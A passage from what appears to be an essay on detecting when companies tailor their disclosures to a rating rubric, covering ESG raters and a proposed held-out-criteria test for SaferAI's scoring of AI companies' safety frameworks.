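| Real changes on the announced topics | Ask for records of practice, such as the dates of fire drills |
| Existing practices newly described | Ask for internal documents from before the rubric appeared |
| Overlooked documents sent in as feedback | Compare the two scores as they stood before feedback |
| Held-out items that are harder to improve | Swap some items between the lists in the next round |
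| Luck | See whether other companies show the same gap |

The same gap at 30 companies would almost rule out luck, but the rater would still need records of practice to tell whether the companies had run drills or only drafted policies. Equal gains on both lists wouldn't prove that the company had improved its conduct, because it might have hired a good consultant to rewrite all its policies, or someone might have leaked the hidden list.

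Another rater's score can serve as a rough substitute for held-out items, since a company that writes for one rubric may not have the other in mind. Kiesel and Schnitzler used S&P Global's scores in this way. But ESG raters disagree a great deal. According to Cornaggia and Cornaggia, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon attributed 56% of the disagreement to differences in how raters measure the same things. A gain in one rating but not the other could therefore reflect differences between the raters more than anything the company did.

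### What raters of AI safety frameworks have tried

Raters of AI companies have begun comparing versions of the companies' frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found that revisions had made some commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification. They also note that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a retreat without a log of changes and the reasons for them. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers reached a similar conclusion about the pledges to pause. Both were looking for weakened promises, whereas writing for the score would move the text closer to the rubric while leaving the company's obligations about the same.

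It is unclear whether anyone has searched safety frameworks for a rubric's wording or scored them on unpublished criteria. A rater could be withholding criteria without saying so, but SaferAI has published its 65 criteria in full.

SaferAI could still run the test if somebody has saved copies of the old frameworks. It could ask a risk expert who hasn't read the latest frameworks to write 20 new criteria from the same sources as the original 65, which drew on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It could then score the frameworks from the 2025 study and their replacements on both lists. Companies couldn't have seen the new criteria when they revised their frameworks, so the criteria would work as held-out items even though nobody planned them in advance.

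Critics could question the test if the expert had learned from the news what the new frameworks say, or if a company had read the same aviation manuals. If a company gained 20 points on the old list but only 5 on the new one, SaferAI also couldn't ask for records of practice on thresholds that the company's models hadn't reached, because none would exist.
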